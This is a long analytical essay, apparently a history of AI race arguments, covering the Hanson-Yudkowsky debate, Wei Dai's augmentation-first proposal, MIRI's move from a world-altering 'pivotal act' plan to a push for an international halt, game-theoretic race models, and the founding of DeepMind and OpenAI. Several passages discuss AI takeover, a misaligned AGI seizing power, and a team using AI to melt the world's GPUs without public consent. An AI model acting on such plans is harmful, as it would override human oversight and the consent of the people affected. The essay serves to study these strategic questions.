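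Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had greatly changed the growth rate of the world economy. Two of them, farming and industry, spread without any single village or factory ending up owning everything. Hanson expected AI to develop in much the same way, with many groups trading, copying and buying improvements from one another, so a project that cut itself off would probably fall behind.

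Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the main point. Better tools had never redesigned their users' brains, but an AI could improve the intelligence it used to make improvements. He expected this feedback to be much stronger than anything in economic history.

Hanson's history cannot rule that out, because it includes no AIs. But it means that anyone who wants to stake the future on a small team bears the burden of proof. If he was right, no project, careful or careless, could save or doom everyone by finishing first. The leading AI companies have so far stayed fairly close together, as he would have expected. This is weaker evidence for his view than it looks, because Yudkowsky's prediction was about an AI that had taken over its own development.

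### Smarter people first

Wei Dai accepted much more of Yudkowsky's picture than Hanson did, but wanted to enhance human intelligence before building Friendly AI. In 2004 he suggested that the institute might do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and preparing for intelligence augmentation. His *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011) proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, trying to delay all significant AI projects until those children grew up, and letting them work on Friendly AI. Drugs, surgery or uploading might also raise intelligence enough.

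His main argument was that there must be one level of intelligence below which people cannot build a superintelligence at all, and another below which they have practically no chance of building a Friendly AI. Humans seemed to him only just clever enough to build an unfriendly one, and it would be a surprising coincidence if the threshold for the harder task were in the same place. He also expected the risk of building an unfriendly AI by accident to rise with the builders' intelligence and then fall, because it takes some intelligence to build anything dangerous, but very clever people would understand what they were doing. He thought humanity might be near the level where this risk is highest.

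One reader objected that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, so a species barely able to invent windmills might eventually build space shuttles if its civilization lasted. Wei Dai replied that there was a time limit. If AI was more than a century away, uploading or augmentation would probably arrive first without any special effort, so the choice mattered only if AI came sooner.

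Yudkowsky had already considered and rejected human augmentation, in a passage that Wei Dai quoted. He compared it to inflating a bird to make an airliner. If building a 747 from scratch was easier, he wrote, "then the wait could be fatal". He argued that if AI was far harder than augmentation, working on it would do no harm. He thought holding off on Friendly AI would help in only a small range of possibilities, and would be useless or harmful in a large range. But he was not very confident that AI was easier or safer, and wrote that he "may switch jobs" if someone found a better way of augmenting people.

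Wei Dai thought this left out a likely case. If augmentation is about as hard as unfriendly AI, and Friendly AI is much harder than either, then trying to build a Friendly AI would take people and money away from augmentation and help unfriendly AI arrive first. A reply in the same thread listed several ways this could happen. People are competitive, so the attempt would give others another reason to build AGI. The team would leak ideas and code unless it had nearly perfect security, and it might build an unfriendly AI by mistake. It would also struggle to campaign for delay while building its own AI.

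Justin Shovelain had independently circulated a document arguing for augmentation first, and told Wei Dai that most of its about two dozen readers agreed or nearly agreed. But augmentation never became a major effort. Wei Dai later suspected that Yudkowsky's optimism about building Friendly AI was part of the reason, but admitted he had no direct evidence. Another participant in the 2025 discussion thought people might have wrongly assumed that MIRI was already working on augmentation, because they kept telling him it must be.

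Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was not convinced that augmentation would have helped. Most existing geniuses do not work on Friendly AI, and in his view they have done more to advance the unfriendly kind. In his simplest model, more geniuses speed up all research equally. If a Friendly AI would take sixty years at the present pace and an unfriendly one thirty, doubling the pace cuts those times to thirty and fifteen years, and the unfriendly AI still comes first. Selecting embryos for good judgment as well as intelligence might change that, but nobody knows how to do it, and parents might not want to.

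This is a strong objection to augmentation alone. It does not apply to the other half of Wei Dai's plan, which was to delay AI so that the new researchers would have time to work. But holding AI back long enough for a generation of children to grow up would be harder than augmentation, and ordinary researchers could use that time too.

Yudkowsky has since come to agree with Wei Dai that cognitive enhancement should come before work on alignment. According to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 update, he and Nate Soares, then MIRI's president, believe that humanity should not attempt to solve alignment at its current level of ability and should leave the problem to the people whom enhancement makes smarter.

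### A limited AI and a single task

The AI Yudkowsky described in 2004 was meant to work out what humanity would want and then act on it indefinitely. People at MIRI later called this kind of AI a sovereign. In the mid-2010s they began to aim for something less ambitious. Eli Tyre, commenting on Wei Dai's 2025 post, tentatively dated the change to about 2016, while Wei Dai's own search suggested 2014 or 2015.

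The smaller machine, a task AI, would carry out limited jobs for its operators. One of those jobs would be a pivotal act, a single large action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The standard example was melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI developers use. After that, a team, probably of uploaded humans, could take its time working on the full problem of Friendliness. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled asking whether the AI might simply make billions of dollars. Her colleagues said the act had to be much bigger "to fix the game board".

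The designers of a task AI need not explain human values to it in full, but it leaves more power with its operators. Once a sovereign is running, its makers have no special control over it, whereas the people in charge of a task AI can keep giving it tasks. MIRI's researchers recognized that this power could be a temptation. Wei Dai raised a more practical objection, that people would start making new GPUs the day after the old ones melted. A pivotal act would therefore be less limited than it sounds, because it would have to keep working until the remaining research was done.

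In 2017 MIRI described a minimal aligned AGI of this kind as part of its route to safety and began a new, engineering-heavy research program. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to publish them. It is hard to know how close anyone there thought they were to building such a system. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the program had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep putting their main efforts into it.

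For the next two years MIRI looked for another plan. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. Then ChatGPT and its successors made AI much more prominent, and politicians began to take the danger seriously. In 2023 MIRI made its main goal an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the institute made this change because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful about governments.

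The institute's race argument had assumed that a careful team might win and that nobody could stop everyone. It gave up the first belief because its own research failed, but gave up the second only in part. In its January 2024 update, MIRI called policy work "very unlikely to save us" but preferred it because every other known plan seemed even less likely to succeed. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose one later.

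In May, Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI's objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that without an international suspension, a catastrophe on the scale of extinction was "extremely likely".

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the change. She thought the organization was better at research than at public persuasion, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more in the next few years. A reader of the update thought it was too early to give up on alignment, since perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried to find an original approach. Physicists had searched for the ether for decades before Einstein showed that they did not need it, and the reader thought a solution to alignment might arrive just as suddenly. That may be so, but MIRI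 did not think there was much time to wait for one. In the fall of 2023, the median forecast among most of its researchers was nine years until AGI.

### The argument reopened

In a post in late 2025, Wei Dai asked whether the plan had been good, given what people knew at the time. He expected its defenders to say that nobody could have known how hard alignment would be, so the plan was worth trying in case alignment was easy. He thought the plan was bad even if alignment was easy, and gave five reasons.

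He first had to establish that there had been such a plan. He described it as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world", then changed this to a "world-altering" one after Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. Habryka had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. He remembered them as always trying to make progress on alignment, start a public research field and make important decision-makers more sensible. Habryka saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever builds a very powerful AI on how to use it to prevent a disaster. He made a partial exception for the years of confidential research, which he knew less about.

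Wei Dai answered that he was talking about an earlier period, and Taylor found Muehlhauser's 2013 footnote, which supported him. The footnote, the founding purpose, the video and the transcript together show that Yudkowsky seriously intended MIRI or a group like it to build the AI. Habryka's memories are good evidence that many of his colleagues worked on something else. After rereading the old discussions, he was more convinced that people had argued over whether to build it, and he thought augmentation now looked much more promising.

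Byrnes took the other side of the main question, describing his comment as three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocate. As he understood the case for the plan, the plan was very bad but every alternative was worse, so Wei Dai needed to compare it with an alternative, not just list its faults. Byrnes also thought that four of the five faults would apply to any group that built a superintelligence, including a large international project.

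#### Untested philosophy

MIRI relied on its own metaethics, an account of what moral claims mean and what makes them true. Wei Dai compares this to inventing your own encryption, which programmers learn not to do because amateurs cannot see the flaws in their own work. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal was supposed to avoid writing one group's morals into the AI, but the proposal is also a controversial philosophical theory, and an error in it would affect everything the AI did.

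Byrnes replied that any other project would also be relying on its own metaethics, "at best". Someone else asked whether a team should defer to academic philosophers, who might be wrong. Wei Dai was concerned about the deadline, because people can hold an unpopular philosophical view and argue for it for decades, but a team that builds the view into a superintelligence may not get to change its mind. This objection is weaker against a task AI, which needs less philosophy, though Wei Dai thought it would still need some.

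#### Problems nobody has noticed

Wei Dai argued that even if alignment were easy, a small team could not be confident that it had found every hidden problem. He concluded that the plan was either pointless, because a cautious team would never launch its AI, or reckless, because the team would launch it anyway. He noted that cryptographers have published a proof that a system was secure, invited everyone to attack it, and discovered years later that the proof rested on a false assumption. A small team working quickly and in secret would have far less help finding such errors.

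Some invented figures show how accurate the team's checks would have to be. Suppose one in ten designs that look finished is safe, and the checks approve every safe design but also one in five unsafe ones. An approved design then has only a 36 percent chance of being safe. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the checks could approve no more than about one in 170 unsafe designs.

Carl Shulman had defended small teams for almost the opposite reason in 2011. He thought one of the main reasons to organize such a team was to have people who could stop and abandon a design they could not show to be safe. Habryka believed that events had borne this out, since MIRI tried its confidential research, saw that it was not working and changed course. But MIRI stopped because its research had failed. It never faced the harder decision of whether to give up a design that seemed to work while a rival was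 about to launch.

Wei Dai's choice between pointless and reckless also assumes that not launching is safe. A team with a 36 percent chance of success would be reckless to launch if the world could wait, but it might be right to go ahead if a rival with almost no chance of success were going to launch the next morning.

#### Power and consent

If the plan had worked, a few people would at some point have had the power to transform or destroy the world, and most of the world would not have trusted them with it. Wei Dai argued that MIRI would therefore have had to break widely held ethical rules. He cited the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want nobody to build superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe.

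Byrnes agreed that these were terrible features of the situation but saw no way to avoid them. He expected that key members of an international project would also end up able to seize power. If its leaders waited for the world's consent, he thought, someone else would build the AI in the meantime. He granted that a more democratic project would follow a more ethical procedure, but did not expect it to produce a better result.

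His reply depends on his belief that a superintelligence needs good ideas rather than much computing power. If he is right, almost anyone might build it, and waiting for consent accomplishes little. If it instead needs huge data centers, governments can inspect them and shut them down, and a project that ignored the public could not claim it had no choice.

A commenter who had signed the statement thought that no one should build AGI, but that if someone was going to do it anyway, it might be right to build it first, provided you really knew how to align it. Wei Dai said he would have been more forgiving if MIRI had said publicly, while it was pursuing its plan, that no one should build AGI. He could not remember it saying so until its latest change of strategy, and the AIs he asked found no example. He did not accept the case for building it first either, because people tend to think of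 themselves as careful and of others as reckless.

#### Inspiring competitors

Finally, Wei Dai argued that the plan "predictably inspired others", including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for advocates of a pause to get attention and money. If so, the plan undermined itself, because its supporters had assumed that entering the race themselves would not draw in more competitors.

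Byrnes distinguished Yudkowsky's attempt to build a Friendly AI from his efforts to tell everyone how important and dangerous superintelligence would be. Wei Dai's evidence was that Shane Legg had learned about AGI from one of Yudkowsky's talks, and that Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes thought none of this concerned MIRI's own attempt to build an AI. He guessed that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful, and so had not founded his company to beat it.

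The distinction is a problem for Wei Dai's alternative as well as for his charge. In 2004 he wanted the institute to put more effort into publicizing the dangers of AI, and if publicity attracted competitors, his strategy might have attracted them too. Byrnes had mixed feelings about the publicity. It probably brought AI closer, but it also helped create the field of alignment research, and he thought people whose lives are at risk should generally be told.

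The claim that the plan had crowded out calls for a pause received less support. When a reader asked for examples, nobody in the discussion gave a clear one. The most plausible mechanism, from the 2011 thread, is that an organization that hopes to build an AI is badly placed to ask everyone else to stop. MIRI made a worldwide halt its main public demand only after it had lost faith in its own technical program.

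## What a race does to safety: models and arguments, 2013–2025

The calculations that made joining the race look sensible left out the chance that rivals would respond to a new competitor by taking fewer safety precautions. In October 2013, the month of Yudkowsky's meeting with MIRI's doubters, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled that response mathematically. Shulman had defended small, careful teams, but the model shows how such a team could take large risks even though nobody in the race wants a disaster.

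### How a lead turns into safety

Each team has a capability *x*, its skill at building AI, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI avoids disaster with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

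A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability, and the stronger one leads by Δ. If the leader picks safety *s*, the trailing team can win only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning at just under that level is worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The trailing team therefore undercuts the leader unless

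*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*)

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. This is the formula in the paper, which skips most of the steps.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The trailing team could win by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, but winning that way would be worth no more to it than losing, which is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If enmity rises to 1, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 70 percent. The leader's ability and lead are unchanged, but it takes more risk because the trailing team minds losing more.

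Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might cut their precautions gradually, each responding to the other's last cut. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave this way. Participants reacted to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. However, the experiment was a game with no lives at stake.

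The model treats safety as a matter of degree, as Shane Legg did. Its results do not apply if every AI built on an unfinished theory is fatal.

### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With *n* teams, the best team's average lead over the second best is μ/(*n* + 1), so adding a third team to a two-team race shrinks the average lead from μ/3 to μ/4.

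They also vary what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to a race with μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Every team knows everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row, but they can make it safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

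*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that the number of labs matters. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. With two labs, each spends 11 percent. With three, each spends 50 percent, and with four, each spends 95 percent, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four. These figures are illustrative, because Gan took the 75 percent from a published scenario and set the strength of competition so that three labs would each spend half their computing power. If every extra lab brings a fixed amount of danger of its own, each lab may slow down as others join, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

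The 2013 result on information has held up less well. Ignorance was always safest in that model, because a team that knows a rival is close behind may cut safety slightly to win. But the model assumed that the team with the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck, so that a weaker team sometimes wins. They found that public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Rivals who learn that they are far apart have less reason to cut safety. They quote Albert Einstein's remark, printed in 1947, that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

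Information is even more useful when rivals can respond to each other over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can agree to go slowly because each threatens to race if the other does. If firms can hide their most capable systems for a while, a firm that cheats builds a bigger lead before the other notices, which makes the agreement harder to sustain.

Nobody can do much about how far AI depends on talent, but Armstrong and colleagues thought people could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They wrote that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to a promise by developers to share extremely large profits. A team that expects a share of the winner's profits has less reason to mind losing.

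### When a careful team joins

According to the race argument, a careful team should enter the race. Suppose two teams are already racing, with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and each has an enmity of 0.5. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.8. The table shows what happens when a third team enters.

| Newcomer's capability | Gap between the top two | Winner's safety level |
| --- | --- | --- |
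| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 1 |

A newcomer with a capability between 0.5 and 1.3 makes a disaster more likely, and in the upper half of that range it does so by winning the race. It makes a disaster less likely only if its lead over the old leader is larger than the old leader's lead over everyone else was. But in the earlier calculations, a careful team with any chance of winning always reduced the risk.

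A newcomer that did not mind losing would do much less harm. Yudkowsky had wanted Singularitarians to count anyone's success as their own, which amounts to an enmity of 0. At a capability of 0.8, a newcomer with an enmity of 0.125 or less would leave the leader free to stay at 0.8. But people who start a project because they distrust everyone else's are unlikely to feel that way, and even if they did, the leader would have to believe them.

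In the 2013 model, every team knows the risks and chooses its precautions accordingly, and no team is careful or careless by nature. The model is therefore a poor description of a race against people who think the danger is imaginary, as Legg thought most AI researchers did in 2008, and a better one of a race between teams that all started out worried.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a later model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. More firms again mean more speed and more danger, but the entry of a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some circumstances. According to a summary from the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), the project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. Rivals in this model slow down when a firm can convince them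 that it will stay cautious. A team that plans to be careful until the last possible moment and then go at full speed, as Yvain had advised Yudkowsky to do, gives them no reason to slow down.

### Whether it is an arms race at all

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thought people had accepted the idea of a race too quickly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she teased the AI safety community for spending a decade and a half trying to design "a godlike super-AI of perfect goodness", giving up, and then dismissing a slowdown because it would require coordinating many people. She did not think a slowdown was obviously right, but she wanted people to judge both plans by the same standard.

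She compared three games. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. In what she called the suicide race, everyone loses ten units if anybody builds. In the version in between, building carries a 50 percent chance of destroying everyone, and otherwise the ordinary arms race applies. These are one player's payoffs:

| | Arms race | 50% chance of doom | Suicide race |
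| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these payoffs, a player in the arms race, where the chance of doom is below 45 percent, should build whatever the other player does. In the suicide race, where the chance is above 90 percent, a player should never build, so having a rival is no reason to build. In the middle game, between those two thresholds, each player should do what the other does.

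Grace made up the payoffs and did not claim that the real thresholds were close to the game's. She also reported that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. In this simple game, someone who believes that should build even if their rival holds back. The game therefore supports her argument against people who expect near-certain death, but it does not show that most people building AI are making a mistake given their own beliefs.

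Her spreadsheet is a better reply to them. Each player divides its effort between speed and safety, and some of its safety work helps the other. In one example, a misaligned AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The other player puts all its effort into speed and is slightly more likely to spoil a good outcome. Putting all effort into safety cuts a player's chance of winning from 50 percent to zero, but half of the safety benefit goes to the other player.

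Even here the best choice is to put everything into safety. If doom is given a value of zero, an all-out race loses, on average, about 14 percent of the value of the best future. Letting the rival win with half of full safety loses about 9.5 percent. A careful team can therefore do more good by helping a careless rival than by beating it, if the rival uses the help. The Singularity Institute had hoped for something similar when it published its guidelines on Friendly AI in 2001.

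Fudenberg and Koh found much the same three-way pattern in a race that unfolds over time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and both firms are in danger whenever the more capable one is ahead of safety research. Let α be the rate at which a firm's progress raises its own profits, β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development. If the firms start level with safety research, they cannot sustain a slow pace when the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, racing regardless of what happens is no longer an equilibrium. Between those values, both racing and going slowly are possible.

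With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would do better if they both went slowly, but a firm that slows down alone only loses its lead. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes restraint easier. But if safety research is already too far behind, the leader keeps racing even when the hazard is high, because it would lose too much by waiting for that research to catch up.

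Firms may also have a selfish reason to wait. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), some firms release AI too early to get ahead, but others hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Holding back for that reason would do little for safety if the first failed experiment killed everyone.

Grace also denied that a slowdown needs a world government. She noted that people avoid eating sand without a treaty, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. If AI were bad enough for its builders, she argued, spreading accurate information might be nearly enough to slow its development. She listed valuable technologies that people had held back for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, nuclear energy and a vaccine against strep A. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of that vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed 500,000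 people a year. These cases show that large profits or benefits do not make a technology unstoppable. They are weaker evidence about a technology that governments expect to decide which country dominates.

### Racing between countries

By 2025 American officials were applying the race argument to China. An article in Lawfare quotes the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind this view: that AGI is feasible soon, that the first country to control it gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate the rest of the world), that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is racing for it or will be.

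They represent the view with a standard prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is better for each country whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, to account for the risk of catastrophe.

That change does not remove the dilemma, since 4 is still more than 3 and 1 is still more than 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they are unsure whether a country should race if it is certain that its opponent will. Their case depends on the country being able to influence its opponent's choice. Suppose the opponent has a 30 percent chance of racing if the country holds back. On the original payoffs, holding back is better only if racing would raise that chance above 95 percent. On the revised payoffs, the threshold is about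 63 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum meant their numbers only to rank the outcomes, but the comparison shows why both the danger and the opponent's reaction matter.

They expect more danger mainly because AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways. A misaligned AGI might take over, but people might also misuse an obedient one, or a country might start a war to stop its enemy from getting one. Society might collapse under a series of shocks, or people might gradually hand over power to machines. If these were five independent risks of 5 percent each, the total would be about 23 percent, and a perfect solution to alignment would reduce it only to about 19 percent. The other risks call for laws, treaties and institutional changes, and a race does not leave enough time for them.

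Racing also makes technical safety work less useful. Much of that work tests whether a system is dangerous, and the results are of little use if nobody can stop development. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced systems to learn how to align them, and that those systems can help with the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this reduces the benefit of going slowly. But the reply offers no way for researchers to make up for having less time with each system.

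They also doubt that winning would bring the expected advantage. A very advanced AI might dominate today's AI but not one only slightly behind it, so a country might need a very large lead. Such a lead would be hard to get because a rival can train its own model on the leader's outputs or steal the model itself, and they rate AI companies' security at about level two or three out of five. A country about to lose for good might also sabotage or bomb the winner's data centers. Like Robin Hanson, they see no guarantee that finishing first would be decisive, but they allow that AI might improve itself fast enough to create such a lead.

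### Restraint that slows only the careful

The best argument for racing is that restraint has no effect on the people who most need it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this argument in an August 2022 post (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He compared AI companies and AI safety researchers to oil companies and environmentalists who go to the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community". In Grace's summary, he worried that a campaign to slow AI would mainly slow the United States, so the outcome would depend on the competence and values of people in other countries. Criticizing AI companies would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful of them, so the reckless ones would build advanced AI first.

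The 2013 model can be used to test this. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, as before, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.6. If the leader instead makes a binding promise never to go below total safety, the other team can win with a safety level just under 0.7 and has no reason to go lower. The leader loses, but the world is slightly safer than if the leader had won at 0.6. If the other team does not believe in the danger and takes no precautions, the leader can still win with a safety level just under 0.3, but disaster is certain if the leader insists on total safety.

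Restraint is therefore harmless or even helpful when a rival cuts corners only to keep up, but terrible when the rival would cut them anyway. Grace's survey figures suggest that fewer AI researchers dismiss the danger than did when Legg complained about them. But a company with worried researchers can still cut corners even when its rivals show restraint.

In Gan's model, in which all the labs are equally careful, restraint by one lab lowers the risk of catastrophe and does not hand victory to the reckless, but it is a poor substitute for a rule that binds every lab. If one of three labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce the share of their computing power devoted to it from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A rule binding all three would lower that chance to 6 percent, so one lab acting alone achieves 27 percent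 of the reduction the rule would.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that with enough competitors, each firm races to build AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Dziuda's explanation to UChicago Harris was "Because other firms are racing." On this account, a company can sincerely warn about AI, keep building it, and ask for rules that would make everyone slow down.

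Grace replied to the worry about other countries by saying that they have no more reason than the United States to build something that would kill them. If the United States would slow down were it not for China, China could propose that both slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who supports racing, called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024, in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), if hostility is moderate or the country that is behind is not very capable, that country does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a larger gap increases safety between mild rivals but reduces it between bitter ones, the opposite of what a team hoping to protect everyone with a big lead would want.

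Alexander later narrowed the case for racing. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he pointed out that whoever "won" electricity or the automobile did not rule the world, and that everyone else soon had them too. He thought being first would matter in a hard takeoff, but that nobody could keep control of an AI that improved so quickly. He thought it would also matter if some people worked out how to align AI and their rivals did not care. In that case, he would want everyone to adopt the solution or, failing that, the people who had it to win. He called that question academic because nobody knew how to align AI.

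## How the argument reached DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 2010–2024

While Katja Grace and Scott Alexander were arguing about a slowdown in 2022, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were building some of the world's most advanced AI. All three companies had founders who worried about the technology before starting them, and all three have some connection to Yudkowsky's circle. Some founders knew people in the circle, and a few have said that its ideas influenced them. Others reasoned in a similar way, which is weak evidence of influence by itself, because anyone who expects dangerous AI and trusts their own team more than others can reach the race argument independently.

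### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a game designer and a neuroscientist. Legg had the longest connection to Yudkowsky of the three. Wei Dai, in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, cited a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000 as Legg's introduction to AGI. Steven Byrnes replied that Yudkowsky did not yet believe in the risk from AI that year. That slightly overstates it, since the Singularity Institute set out in July 2000 to build a *Friendly* AI, but Yudkowsky was certainly still in a hurry. Legg is more likely to have come away enthusiastic than cautious.

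Shane Legg was already interested in general intelligence. According to a copy of his Wikipedia article, he wrote his 1996 master's thesis on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of how to make predictions from any kind of data. In the early 2000s he and Ben Goertzel popularized the term AGI, when talking about it "would put you on the lunatic fringe".

DeepMind's founders did not publish a case for racing. Legg had come closest in 2008, when he argued against Yudkowsky that a careful team should make the first powerful AGI as safe as it can without waiting for a complete theory. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century. He saw the rivals as careless researchers in general, not any particular company.

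DeepMind's founders met their early investor Peter Thiel through Yudkowsky, according to two accounts that differ slightly on the details. Wei Dai says that Yudkowsky introduced them, but that he could not find out why. According to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel and won his backing at an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted with Thiel's money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute, also invested. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he said he had joined the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

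Hassabis said on DeepMind's podcast in 2022 that he had always imagined developers would pause work on performance as AI approached the dangerous stage. They would then analyze their systems in detail, perhaps with mathematical proofs and help from the world's best minds. Like Yudkowsky's "controlled ascent" of 2001, the plan depended on having no rival close behind. That was a reasonable hope in 2010, but by 2015 Google owned DeepMind and another group was forming to catch up with DeepMind.

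### OpenAI

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails released mostly through Musk's later lawsuit.

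Altman assumed that nobody could stop AI from being built and that it mattered who built it first. He did not explain what was wrong with Google or why a new laboratory would be safer. In June he proposed that the lab create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", since a future with widely distributed power seemed the safest to him. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". He promised that the lab would support all regulation and planned a public letter on the subject, but he wanted to get the lab going before releasing the letter.

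Explaining his distrust of Google, Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a founder of Google, called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favors humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Quoted at greater length in Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine as long as the AI survived. This is only Musk's account of a private conversation, given in a lawsuit against his former partners. If it is accurate, Page held a view close to one that Yudkowsky was prepared to defend in 2000.

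Musk wanted an open-source nonprofit, which he saw as the opposite of Google. In November 2015 he suggested calling it "Freemind", to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), The Verge's list of trial exhibits.

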